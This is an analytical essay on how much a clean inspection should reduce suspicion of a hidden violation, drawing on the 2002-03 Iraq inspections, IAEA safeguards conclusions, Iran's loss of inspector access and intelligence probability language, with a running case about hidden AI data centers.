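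The commitment has to be binding, because an inspector who expects the state to comply would see an inspection as a waste and skip it if free to do so. A treaty that requires inspectors to follow the draw solves this problem.

In this version of the game, a null result is no evidence of whether the state cheated. The state cheats only after the last inspection, so the inspectors never catch it. In the two-period example, it cheats a third of the time. The inspectors find nothing whether or not it cheated, so the likelihood ratio is 1. All the assurance comes from deterrence, which ends when the inspections run out.

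Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the average number of inspections instead of the exact number. If each month had an independent 25% chance of an inspection, there would be three a year on average, and the state could never know that the year's last inspection had passed. A violation in any month would carry a 25% risk of inspection, enough to deter a state that would lose four times as much if caught as it could gain. However, the inspectors' workload would be uneven, and about 3% of years would have no inspections.

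### When a state grants or refuses access

Inspectors also learn from how a state responds to a request for a visit. Suppose a state that hides a facility would refuse 80% of the time, and an innocent state would refuse 20% of the time, perhaps to protect military or commercial secrets. A refusal is then four times as likely from a guilty state, so in the running case it raises the probability of a hidden facility from 10% to 31%. Consent lowers the probability to 2.7% before the visit takes place.

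The visit itself may then add less evidence than expected. A state that is hiding a facility and agrees to a visit probably has reason to think the inspectors will fail. Suppose inspectors would normally have a 90% chance of exposing a facility, but only a 30% chance when the state hiding it has let them in. A clean visit then lowers the probability that a facility exists from 2.7% to 1.9%, but an analyst using the 90% figure would report 0.3%.

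The state's response also depends on how much it loses by refusing a visit. Suppose the facility, if it exists, is at the suspect site, a visit there has a 60% chance (d) of exposing it, and the loss from exposure (b) is four times the gain from keeping it secret (g). If refusing brings a loss of r but keeps the facility secret, the state should refuse when r is below d × (g + b). Here that threshold is 3g, or three-quarters of the loss from exposure.

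| Cost of refusing | What a guilty state does | What the inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3g | Refuses | Consent clears the state; a refusal raises the probability to 36% |
| Above 3g | Agrees to the visit | Consent means nothing; a clean visit lowers the probability to 4.3% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case: prior probability 10%. In the first row, innocent states refuse 20% of the time; in the second, they always agree.*

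If the penalty for refusing an inspection is low, a state's response to the request is informative, but a guilty state can refuse and keep its facility. A high penalty leads guilty states to admit inspectors, who then expose the facility 60% of the time. An agreement meant to stop violations should therefore punish refusals almost as severely as violations, even though a state's willingness to admit inspectors would then no longer be a sign of innocence.

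These figures change if the facility could be elsewhere. A state with nothing at the suspect site loses little by opening it, so its consent to an inspection there provides almost no evidence about the rest of the country.

North Korea's record shows how hard the refusal rates are to estimate. It refused to open the two waste sites at Yongbyon when the evidence against it was good, but it also resisted the visit to Kumchang-ri, where the tunnels were empty. A very secretive state may resist nearly every request, in which case its refusal should change the probability only slightly. If such a state refused 90% of visits when innocent and 95% when guilty, a refusal would raise the probability in the running case from 10% to 10.5%.

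## Why were the clean inspections of Iraq in 2002 and 2003 not believed?

From November 2002 to March 2003, Iraq let United Nations inspectors into almost every place they asked to see, and they found no stocks of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States and Britain remained convinced that Iraq had such weapons and invaded in March. Their own search teams then concluded that the stocks had been gone for years. Even so, some of the governments' reasons for dismissing the inspectors' findings were good.

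### Why trust was low

Iraq had passed inspections before while breaking the rules. The IAEA checked its declared nuclear material for years and reported nothing wrong, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons program. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency had concentrated for twenty years on declared material at declared sites. It looked for undeclared production at those sites but not elsewhere in the country, so its clean reports were almost no evidence about secret sites.

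The ceasefire required Iraq to declare all its weapons of mass destruction to the IAEA and to a new inspectorate, UNSCOM. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that Iraq at first denied having a nuclear program and declared no biological program. He said UNSCOM's inspectors grew suspicious when they entered buildings with fresh paint, but never caught anyone in the act. Iraq admitted the biological program only in 1995, the year Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and confirmed it. For four years, inspectors with the right to go anywhere had failed to expose the program, even though its large production facilities stood until UNSCOM destroyed them in 1996.

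Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for nearly four years. Anyone estimating the miss probability β in 2002 therefore had two famous misses to consider and no recent inspections to weigh against them.

### The estimate of October 2002

In a National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. An official who later defended the estimate said, in a statement reproduced by ProCon, that the agencies had high confidence in the chemical and biological judgments and moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have nuclear weapons.

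In the estimate, the agencies also acknowledged that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs. They attributed this to Iraqi deception, writing that "we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts." But they would also have seen very little if Iraq had had few such programs. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left out the words "we judge" and presented this explanation as fact, stating that Baghdad "hides large portions" of its efforts.

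According to the Iraq Inquiry, the estimate also described mobile biological weapons plants that "can evade detection." A reader who accepted this would have expected inspectors to find nothing, whether or not the plants existed.

### What the inspectors did and found

Blix now led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) gives the final totals.

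| | Inspections | Sites | Sites never inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC (chemical and biological weapons, missiles) | 731 | 411 | 88 |
| IAEA (nuclear weapons) | 237 | 148 | 27 |

UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived without notice. By the end of February 2003, they had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis ever knew in advance which sites would be inspected, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). They had also taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results so far matched Iraq's declarations.

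The inspectors did find some forbidden items: 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons, at most a liter of an ingredient for mustard gas, and many illegally imported missile engines. They also supervised the destruction of 72 missiles that Iraq had declared but that could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. They found no mobile weapons plants.

Blix's reports to the Security Council became more favorable to Iraq over time. In January, *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003) said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and listed weapons that Iraq could not account for. In February, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) warned against concluding that those weapons existed, but did not rule it out. By March 7, Iraq was cooperating much more. *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003) reported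 no evidence of mobile or underground weapons plants and said that the remaining work would take months.

The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, was more definite the same day. In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he said that three months of intrusive inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear program. He also rejected two of the main pieces of evidence for one, saying that Iraq had probably bought its aluminum tubes for rockets rather than for enriching uranium, and that the documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic.

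The inspectors withdrew on March 18, and the invasion began a day later. The United States then sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to find the weapons. In the fall of 2004, the group reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It found a few old chemical shells but no sign that Iraq had resumed production. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild his programs once sanctions ended.

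### How much could a null result change?

Nobody published a probability before the war, but we can reconstruct the reasoning with illustrative numbers. Suppose a government was 90% sure that Iraq had hidden stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

| Chance that the inspections would miss existing stocks (β) | Probability of stocks after a null result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 70% | 86% |
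| 30% | 73% |

*Illustrative figures: prior probability 90%, no unresolved false alarms.*

Even inspections with a 70% chance of finding the stocks would have left this government believing they probably existed. A government that expected Iraq to hide everything successfully had in effect set β, the chance of missing the stocks, at 100%, so a failed search could not change its mind.

A β of 100% is logically consistent, but it implies that the inspections could not find anything, which its supporters did not always accept. A government that thought the inspections might succeed had to count their failure as evidence against the existence of stocks. William Ehrman, a British official, told the Iraq Inquiry that his side had never been more than "moderately hopeful." If that meant a 30% chance of finding existing stocks, β was 70%. Given the original 90% probability that stocks existed, there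 was a 27% chance of a find, which would have raised that probability to 100%, and a 73% chance of a null result, which would have lowered it to 86%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, must equal the original 90%, so if a find would raise the probability, a null result must lower it.

A clean inspection can still look like confirmation of deceit. Suppose the 90% probability that Iraq had hidden stocks consisted of a 60% chance that it had hidden them very well and a 30% chance that it had hidden them carelessly. Suppose also that inspectors had a 5% chance of finding very well hidden stocks and an 80% chance of finding carelessly hidden ones. The overall chance that inspectors would miss hidden stocks, β, is then 70%, as before.

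| Hypothesis | Before the inspections | After a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks exist, very well hidden | 60% | 78% |
| Stocks exist, carelessly hidden | 30% | 8% |
| No stocks | 10% | 14% |

*Illustrative figures.*

An analyst who believed in clever concealment would see the probability of that theory rise by 18 percentage points and might feel vindicated, even though the total probability that stocks existed had fallen. The mistake is to compare clever concealment only with careless concealment, and not with the theory that there were no stocks, which had also become more likely.

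### Testing the concealment hypothesis

A claim of perfect concealment can sometimes be tested by checking what else would be true if it were correct. If Iraq was clearing sites before each visit, it needed to know in advance where the inspectors were going, and it probably left traces in the samples they took. UNMOVIC looked for evidence of both and found none. This was a reason to put β below 100%, though it doesn't prove that no site was cleared.

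On February 5, US Secretary of State Colin Powell had shown the Security Council satellite images as evidence that Iraq was cleaning up sites. Blix responded to the one case his team knew well, in which analysts had identified trucks at a munitions depot as decontamination vehicles. He said the two images of the depot were taken several weeks apart, and the movement of munitions between those dates could just as easily have been routine. Iraq had also declared the depot, so it would have expected an inspection there.

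The alleged mobile plants were harder to test, because finding no truck at one site did not rule out a truck somewhere else. UNMOVIC inspected several suspected sites and found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. The main source for the story, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, later admitted that he had made it up.

Even after the occupation, some people argued that Iraq had hidden its weapons by moving them to Syria. The WMD Commission, the American inquiry led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, replied in a footnote that Iraq had nothing left to move by March 2003, except perhaps some old chemical shells. The New York Sun's *Circular Reasoning* objected that this assumed what it was meant to prove, and pointed to increased truck traffic toward Syria before the war. However, the Survey Group had also questioned the people who ran the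 programs and read their records, which gave evidence that Iraq had stopped making the weapons, wherever it might have stored them. The objection would be strong if the group had only searched empty storerooms.

The owner of a hidden data center cannot drive it away, but someone could similarly claim that it is underground, disguised or spread over many buildings. Before the search, an analyst should ask anyone who claims this what the concealment would look like and how inspectors could notice it.

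### Empty sites as a test of sources

Intelligence agencies also told UNMOVIC where they thought weapons were. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that his teams made about 30 inspections based on these tips. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information* puts the number of sites at around three dozen. According to Ehrman, Britain alone named 19 sites, and inspectors visited about 10 of them.

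According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told Prime Minister Tony Blair in February 2003 that only three of the sites named by intelligence had produced any result. None had weapons of mass destruction. One tip led to a private home with documents on enriching uranium by laser, and others led to ordinary munitions. The sources had apparently seen Iraq moving weapons, but they or their handlers were wrong about what kind. Blix later said London and Washington should have realized from this that their sources were poor.

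An empty site named by a source is much stronger evidence than an empty site chosen at random. If stocks were equally likely to be at any of a thousand places, finding nothing at ten of them would lower the probability only from 90% to 89.9%. But suppose a source has named the ten sites, and analysts believe one of the following:

| Hypothesis | Before the visits | Chance that all ten sites are empty | After ten empty sites |
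|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks exist, and the source knows where | 65% | 10% | 16% |
| Stocks exist, but the source is wrong about the sites | 25% | 100% | 60% |
| No stocks, and the source is wrong | 10% | 100% | 24% |

*Illustrative figures.*

The probability that the source is reliable falls from 65% to 16%, and the probability that stocks exist falls from 90% to 76%. The same analysts would have put the probability of stocks at about 71% based on Iraq's history alone, so most of what the source had added is gone.

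The 10% in the first row is the chance that Iraq had emptied every site in time. If analysts are sure that Iraq would always do so, the figure is 100% and they learn nothing from the visits about the source or the weapons. Whether Iraq had advance warning therefore mattered a great deal. Blix told the Security Council in March that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

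### Why suspicion was reasonable

Iraq had a history of deception, and it also could not fully account for its chemical and biological weapons. An Iraqi air force document showed that the country had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but Iraq had declared dropping 19,500. The missing 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tons of chemical agent. Iraq said it had made 8,500 liters of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but it had no convincing proof. It had also left out of its new declaration a table showing 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, enough for about 5,000 liters of concentrated anthrax. Blix thought the omission looked deliberate because someone had renumbered the pages.

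Iraq also did not behave like a country with nothing to hide. Blix contrasted it with South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and welcomed inspectors. Iraq at first put conditions on surveillance flights, and the authorities seemed to be behind demonstrations against the inspectors. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews with scientists and got 14.

Gaps in Iraq's weapons records were evidence of hidden stocks, but how strong depended on how likely an innocent Iraq was to have them. Blix recalled that he had thought the Iraqis were very good bookkeepers, so figures that did not add up made him suspicious. He later realized that they had hurriedly buried some weapons at the end of the Gulf War without recording it. Suppose there was a 90% chance of gaps if Iraq was hiding stocks. The gaps would then raise a 50% probability of hidden stocks to 82% if a well-organized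 innocent state would have them 20% of the time, but only to 56% if an innocent state that had just lost a war would have them 70% of the time.

Iraq had also made its disarmament almost impossible to prove. It had destroyed most of the weapons in 1991 without inviting inspectors, which was a violation. By 2003, UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could measure how much anthrax had been poured into the ground twelve years earlier. Blix suspected that Iraq resisted surveillance flights partly out of wounded pride, and that the government may have wanted to protect the scientists whom inspectors asked to interview.

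Incomplete cooperation also mattered because the Security Council had demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation, so Iraq could be in breach without having any weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote on February 17 that there was ample evidence, including from Blix, that Iraq was not complying. That may have been a fair reading of Blix's reports, but it concerned Iraq's legal duty to cooperate and did not establish that Iraq was hiding weapons.

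### What the inquiries concluded

Britain's Butler review mainly blamed the sources of the intelligence. AP's *Inquiry says British Iraq intelligence "seriously flawed"* (2004) reports that the review found some of them "seriously flawed" or "unreliable". The reviewers were also surprised that nobody had reassessed the intelligence in early 2003, as inspections kept finding nothing. According to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*, the Iraq Inquiry similarly concluded that the government should have questioned its assumptions after about 700 inspections had found nothing.

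According to the Arms Control Association, the WMD Commission found failures at every stage from collection onward and concluded that US intelligence had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments." The commission acknowledged that Iraq was very hard to gather intelligence on and that the United States had no embassy there. But it found that leading analysts had accepted evidence for the weapons at face value and dismissed evidence against them as Iraqi deception, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The American Conservative's *Incompetently or Dishonestly, Iraq Evidence Was Skewed*.

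Dismissing contrary reports as deception can make an analyst nearly certain even when the evidence as a whole favors neither side. If five independent reports each double the odds that weapons exist and five others each halve them, an analyst who starts at 50% should end at 50%. An analyst who dismisses the second five as deception ends at 97%.

In the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, commission member Walter Slocombe said analysts had also failed to ask what they would expect to see if Saddam Hussein had no weapons programs. Without an answer, they had no likelihood ratio for any of their evidence. The commission found no overt evidence that anyone had politicized the assessments, but Slocombe described a government mindset that was not receptive to other views.

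The political scientist Robert Jervis was more forgiving in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He thought the agencies were far too certain and paid too little attention to the absence of reports they should have received if the programs existed. But he also argued that their conclusion was the most plausible one at the time, and that better analysis would have made them less confident without leading them to the opposite view.

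### How far should a careful analyst have moved by March 2003?

The clean inspections should have weakened the claim that Iraq had a nuclear program more than the claims about its other weapons. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that a nuclear program needs large facilities and a chain of connected steps, so finding one part leads inspectors to the next. ElBaradei argued in February 2003 that inspectors could judge whether a state had a nuclear program even without its full cooperation, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*. His teams also found that most of Iraq's industry had deteriorated badly since 1998.

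Suppose an analyst put the probability that Iraq had revived its nuclear program at 60% in October 2002, but would have said 33% without the evidence from the aluminum tubes and the uranium documents. Once the IAEA had discredited both, the analyst should have lowered the estimate to 33%. If the inspections had an 85% chance of finding a revived program, their failure to find one should have lowered it further, to 7%.

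The evidence was weaker for chemical and biological stocks, which need much less space than a nuclear program. Blix thought, though, that inspectors were much more likely to find stocks than test tubes or computer files. The table combines the ten empty sites from the earlier example with the results of all other inspections.

| Chance that a good source's ten sites would all be empty | Other inspections miss 30% | Other inspections miss 60% | Other inspections miss 90% |
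|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| 50% | 63% | 78% | 84% |
| 100% | 73% | 84% | 89% |

*Illustrative probabilities that stocks exist, from a prior of 90%.*

The bottom row is for analysts who learned nothing about their sources. The lack of any sign of advance warning favors the upper rows, and UNSCOM's long failure to expose the biological program is a reason not to rely on the left-hand column. An analyst who chose the middle of the top row would have ended at 65%, far below the high confidence of the October estimate, but would still have thought that Iraq probably had some stocks. The inspections should have had almost no effect on the probability that Iraq had a few vials or prototypes.

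Blix seems to have held a similar view. When he told Blair about the empty sites, he also said that he still tended to think Iraq was hiding weapons, though perhaps not many after all. He warned that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" to invade with 250,000 men and find very little. Blair replied that the intelligence was clear, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

The extra months Blix asked for could have reduced the doubt further. If a second round of inspections had the same 60% miss probability, independent of the first, finding nothing would have lowered the probability from 65% to 53%. A third such round would have lowered it to 40%. These reductions would have been smaller if the same cause could make more than one round miss.

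Better estimates might not have prevented the war. Blair told the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that the invasion had been right even if there was only a "possibility" that Saddam Hussein could develop weapons of mass destruction, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Inspectors could not have ruled out that possibility, because it concerned what Iraq might do in the future. A more accurate posterior probability would not change the decision of a government that takes this position, and the government should say so before it asks inspectors to search.

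## How should the remaining doubt be stated?

In Iraq, the inspectors reported what they had not found, and governments estimated the probabilities themselves. Official bodies still differ in how they report finding nothing. The IAEA draws a conclusion without giving a probability, US intelligence agencies use words that stand for fixed percentage ranges, and arms-control negotiators have mainly asked whether they would discover a serious violation in time.

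### The IAEA's broader conclusion

The strongest thing the IAEA can say in its annual statement about a state it inspects is that all nuclear material there "remained in peaceful activities," which it calls the broader conclusion. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), this conclusion requires three null results: no sign that the state diverted declared material, no sign of undeclared production at declared sites, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

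Only states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force can receive it. The agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, and the protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

| Agreements in force | Conclusion for 2023 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Both, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 74 |
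| Both, evaluation unfinished | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 62 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 45 |
| Neither, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the first | None | 4 |

*From the IAEA's statement, leaving out North Korea and the states whose agreements are of other types.*

For 2025, 75 states received the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

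The agency began to draw this conclusion because of its failure in Iraq. *IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, describes how the agency admitted in its statement for 1991 that violations could go undetected, particularly at undeclared sites. In February 1992, its governing board confirmed that inspectors had to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. A reform program led to the model additional protocol in 1997, and the first two states received the broader conclusion for 1999.

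The IAEA gives no probability with its conclusion about undeclared activities, and an outsider cannot work one out. At declared sites, the agency measures its performance by the chance of detecting a diversion within a set time. Hibbs and colleagues say it would be useful to learn more about how the agency measures its search for undeclared activities. The agency provides no prior probability either, because it says its analysis of routes to a weapon does not judge a state's intentions. It did acknowledge in an internal 2002 framework that all safeguards conclusions are uncertain, and Hibbs and colleagues suggest that its annual reports should repeat this.

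The same sentence can therefore follow a search that would probably have found a secret plant or one that would probably have missed it. Small doubts also add up over many states. If each of the 75 had an independent 0.5% chance of hiding something, the chance that at least one conclusion was wrong would be 31%. The public hears little of this doubt. The Gulf News headline on *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) said the country had secured the agency's "highest nuclear safeguards assurance."

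A wrong conclusion could also make later detection less likely. Once the agency concludes that a state has no secret plant for extracting plutonium, it can inspect some power reactors once a year instead of four times, according to the Arms Control Association.

The wording does have a clear advantage in letting the agency withhold the conclusion without accusing anyone. Ukraine again did not receive it for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from some declared material, although the agency found nothing that would raise a proliferation concern. Another state that had previously received the conclusion did not receive it for 2019 (IAEA, 2020). The agency does use a probability word when it believes that something existed. It judges that the building destroyed in Syria in 2007 was "very likely" an undeclared reactor.

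### How Iran lost its assurance

The IAEA had less assurance to withdraw in Iran's case. Iran stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2021, so the agency could offer no credible assurance about undeclared sites, but it still vouched for declared material in its statement for 2023. Iran and the IAEA disagreed about what a lack of evidence meant. In 2025, Iran's Permanent Mission argued in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the absence of any evidence of military diversion reaffirmed that the program was peaceful. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its board that he could not give assurance that the program was peaceful until Iran helped to resolve the IAEA's outstanding questions.

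Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency and stopped sending its accounting reports (IAEA, 2025). That November, Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that inspectors had returned to several undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. By then the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge," meaning it could no longer follow the nuclear material from one check to the next.

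A year later, on November 13, 2026, the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion." It could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It also did not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant was, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Yet Grossi had said in June that the widespread impression was that the highly enriched uranium had not moved. The agency could no longer vouch for the material, but it had not concluded that Iran had diverted it.

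Once inspectors lose access, their old results go out of date and no new ones replace them. Suppose the probability that the state in the running case has a hidden data center is 3.8% after a clean search, and the state then shuts out inspectors for 17 months, as long as Iran had by the time of that report. If the chance that it starts a new project is 2% a year, the probability rises to 6.6%. If the absence of inspectors raises that chance to 1% a month, the probability reaches 19%.

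The refusal might add to the suspicion, but probably not much in a case like Iran's. Iran told the IAEA (2026) that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable." A state with nothing to hide might also keep inspectors out if it feared more bombing.

### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a set of standards from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The 2015 version gives each probability word a percentage range.

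| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20% to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45% to 55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95% to 99% |

These ranges are too coarse to show much of the effect of a null result. A search that lowers the probability of a hidden facility from 19% to 6% cuts it by about two-thirds, but both values count as "very unlikely." At the bottom of the scale, "almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, a fivefold difference in risk.

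Other bodies define the same words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of at most 10%. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for roughly 25% to 35%, compared with the American range of 20% to 45%.

ICD 203 separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment are. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. For example, "We have low confidence that there is no facility" could mean that a facility is likely, or that one is unlikely but the evidence is weak.

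The distinction matters for a null result because two searches can produce the same posterior probability for very different reasons. Suppose two teams both report 3.8%. One has tested its methods on disguised buildings and thinks its miss probability is between 30% and 42%, which puts the posterior between 3.2% and 4.5%. The other has guessed its miss probability and would accept anything from 10% to 80%, which puts the posterior between 1.1% and 8.2%. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could change the estimate. The last is especially useful to a government deciding whether to pay for another search.

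### What readers think the words mean

People can agree on a phrase while having very different odds in mind. Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him, and their odds varied between 20 to 80 and 80 to 20.

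Kent proposed fixed ranges, such as 87% to 99% for "almost certain," but readers don't reliably apply published ranges. David Budescu and colleagues asked people, first in the United States and later in 24 countries, what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They were more accurate when the sentence itself included the range.

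Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found the same for ICD 203 in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), an online experiment with 924 people. When readers saw only the words, their interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time. Adding the range in brackets after each word raised this to 66%. A table of ranges that readers had to open, or a note that appeared when they hovered over the word, made little difference. An inspectorate that defines "very unlikely" in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to use their own definition.

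Phrases that express similar probabilities can also lead readers to different conclusions. In experiments by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose success was "quite uncertain," although people give the two phrases similar probabilities. "A hidden facility cannot be ruled out" and "a hidden facility is doubtful" could both describe a probability of 4%, but the first sounds like a warning and the second sounds reassuring.

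### The case for and against numbers

Kent favored stating probabilities as numbers. He called his own side mathematicians and his opponents poets, and the two sides still disagree. The usual objection to numbers is that a figure like 3.8% looks like a measurement when it rests on a guess. Publishing either a prior or a final probability that a named state is cheating would also sound like an accusation.

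The evidence on accuracy favors stating the doubt as a number. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to broad categories like those in ICD 203. This made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. But those forecasters received frequent feedback on questions that were soon settled. Analysts may never learn whether a state was hiding a data center, so they have little chance to become as well calibrated.

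Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether numerical estimates make officials reckless. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), national security professionals who read estimates in numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information than those who read them in words. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were already poor at estimating.

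An inspectorate can meet most of these objections if it publishes numbers only for the search, which trials can at least partly test, and lets governments set the prior. Rounding the results and giving a range would also avoid false precision, since 3.8% is more exact than any of the figures used to calculate it.

### Detecting a violation in time

Arms-control officials have an older test for how much doubt is acceptable. In 1988, when the US Senate was considering a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined "effective verification" as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. The Carter administration had used a similar test, which it called "adequate verification."

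Officials applying this standard must decide which violations are significant and how long a response would take, since inspectors don't have to catch every violation. Those decisions determine what size of facility a search must find and by when. For the three-year project with a nine-month response, the relevant detection probability is the 61% chance of discovery by month 27, not the 70% chance by month 36.

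Nuclear safeguards inspectors put numbers on the same idea. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity," roughly enough material for one bomb, within a set detection time. That detection time is related to conversion time, which the IAEA, as quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, defines as the time needed to turn material into the metal parts of a weapon. For a data center, the equivalent would be the time a hidden site of a given size needs to produce a dangerous AI system, which is much harder to estimate than the time needed to process uranium.

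The standard handles small violations poorly, because ten sites that are each too small to matter could be significant together. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations. Nitze's definition also doesn't specify how likely detection must be, so two governments could accept it and still disagree about whether 61% is enough.

### A model statement for the running case

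Suppose that the search in the running case has an 80% chance of finding a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents that its methods can see, but that 20% of possible facilities are invisible to them. The miss probability is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. An inspectorate could report the result like this:

> Between January and June, we searched the whole country for operating data centers of 100,000 H100-equivalents, using satellite images and electricity records, and visited every building that either method flagged. We found no undeclared facility. If one existed, we estimate that we had a 64% chance of finding it. This assumes that our methods cannot detect one in five such facilities, which is a judgment that could reasonably range from 10% to 40%, and that they find 80% of the others, based on trials on disguised buildings. A government that put the probability of such a facility at 10%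 before the search should now put it at about 4%, or between 3% and 6% given our uncertainty about undetectable sites. A government that started at 2% should now be at about 0.7%, and one that started at 30% should be at about 13%. We had only a 5% chance of finding a facility of 2,000 H100-equivalents, so a starting probability of 10% for a site that small falls only to 9.5%. Our result does not cover computing power that the state uses abroad or facilities that began operating after June. We would raise our estimate if an audit could not account for enough chips to fill such a facility, if further trials showed that we miss more disguised sites than we estimated, or if the state refused access. We would lower it if a method with different weaknesses also found nothing.

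*All figures are illustrative.*

Governments can see from the range for undetectable sites how confident the inspectorate is, and they can use that range in their own calculations. Stating in advance what would change the estimate also makes later evidence harder to reinterpret. For example, if an audit is three times as likely to leave that many chips unexplained when a facility exists as when none does, such a result would raise the 4% to about 11%.

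### Acting, waiting or searching again

Whether a remaining 4% probability is acceptable depends on what the government could do about it. Suppose a hidden facility would cause 100 units of harm. The government could prevent all of it by leaving the agreement and taking countermeasures, but doing so would cause 10 units of harm whether or not a facility exists. Acting is then better than waiting only if the probability of a facility is above 10/100, or 10%.

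Searching again is usually a third option. Suppose a different method costs 1 unit and has a 50% chance of finding a facility that the first search missed. The government acts if the new search finds something, or if the search finds nothing but the probability that a facility exists is still above 10%.

| Prior | After the first search | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of searching again |
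|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.8 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 13% | 13.4 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 26% | 26.5 | 10 | 11.0 |

*Illustrative figures for the running case, with a miss probability of 36% in the first search.*

The trusting government in the first row should accept the result, and the two in the middle should pay for another search. The most suspicious government should act at once, because even if a second search found nothing, its probability would still be 15%, which is above its threshold for acting. All four can accept the same inspectors' report and reasonably act differently.

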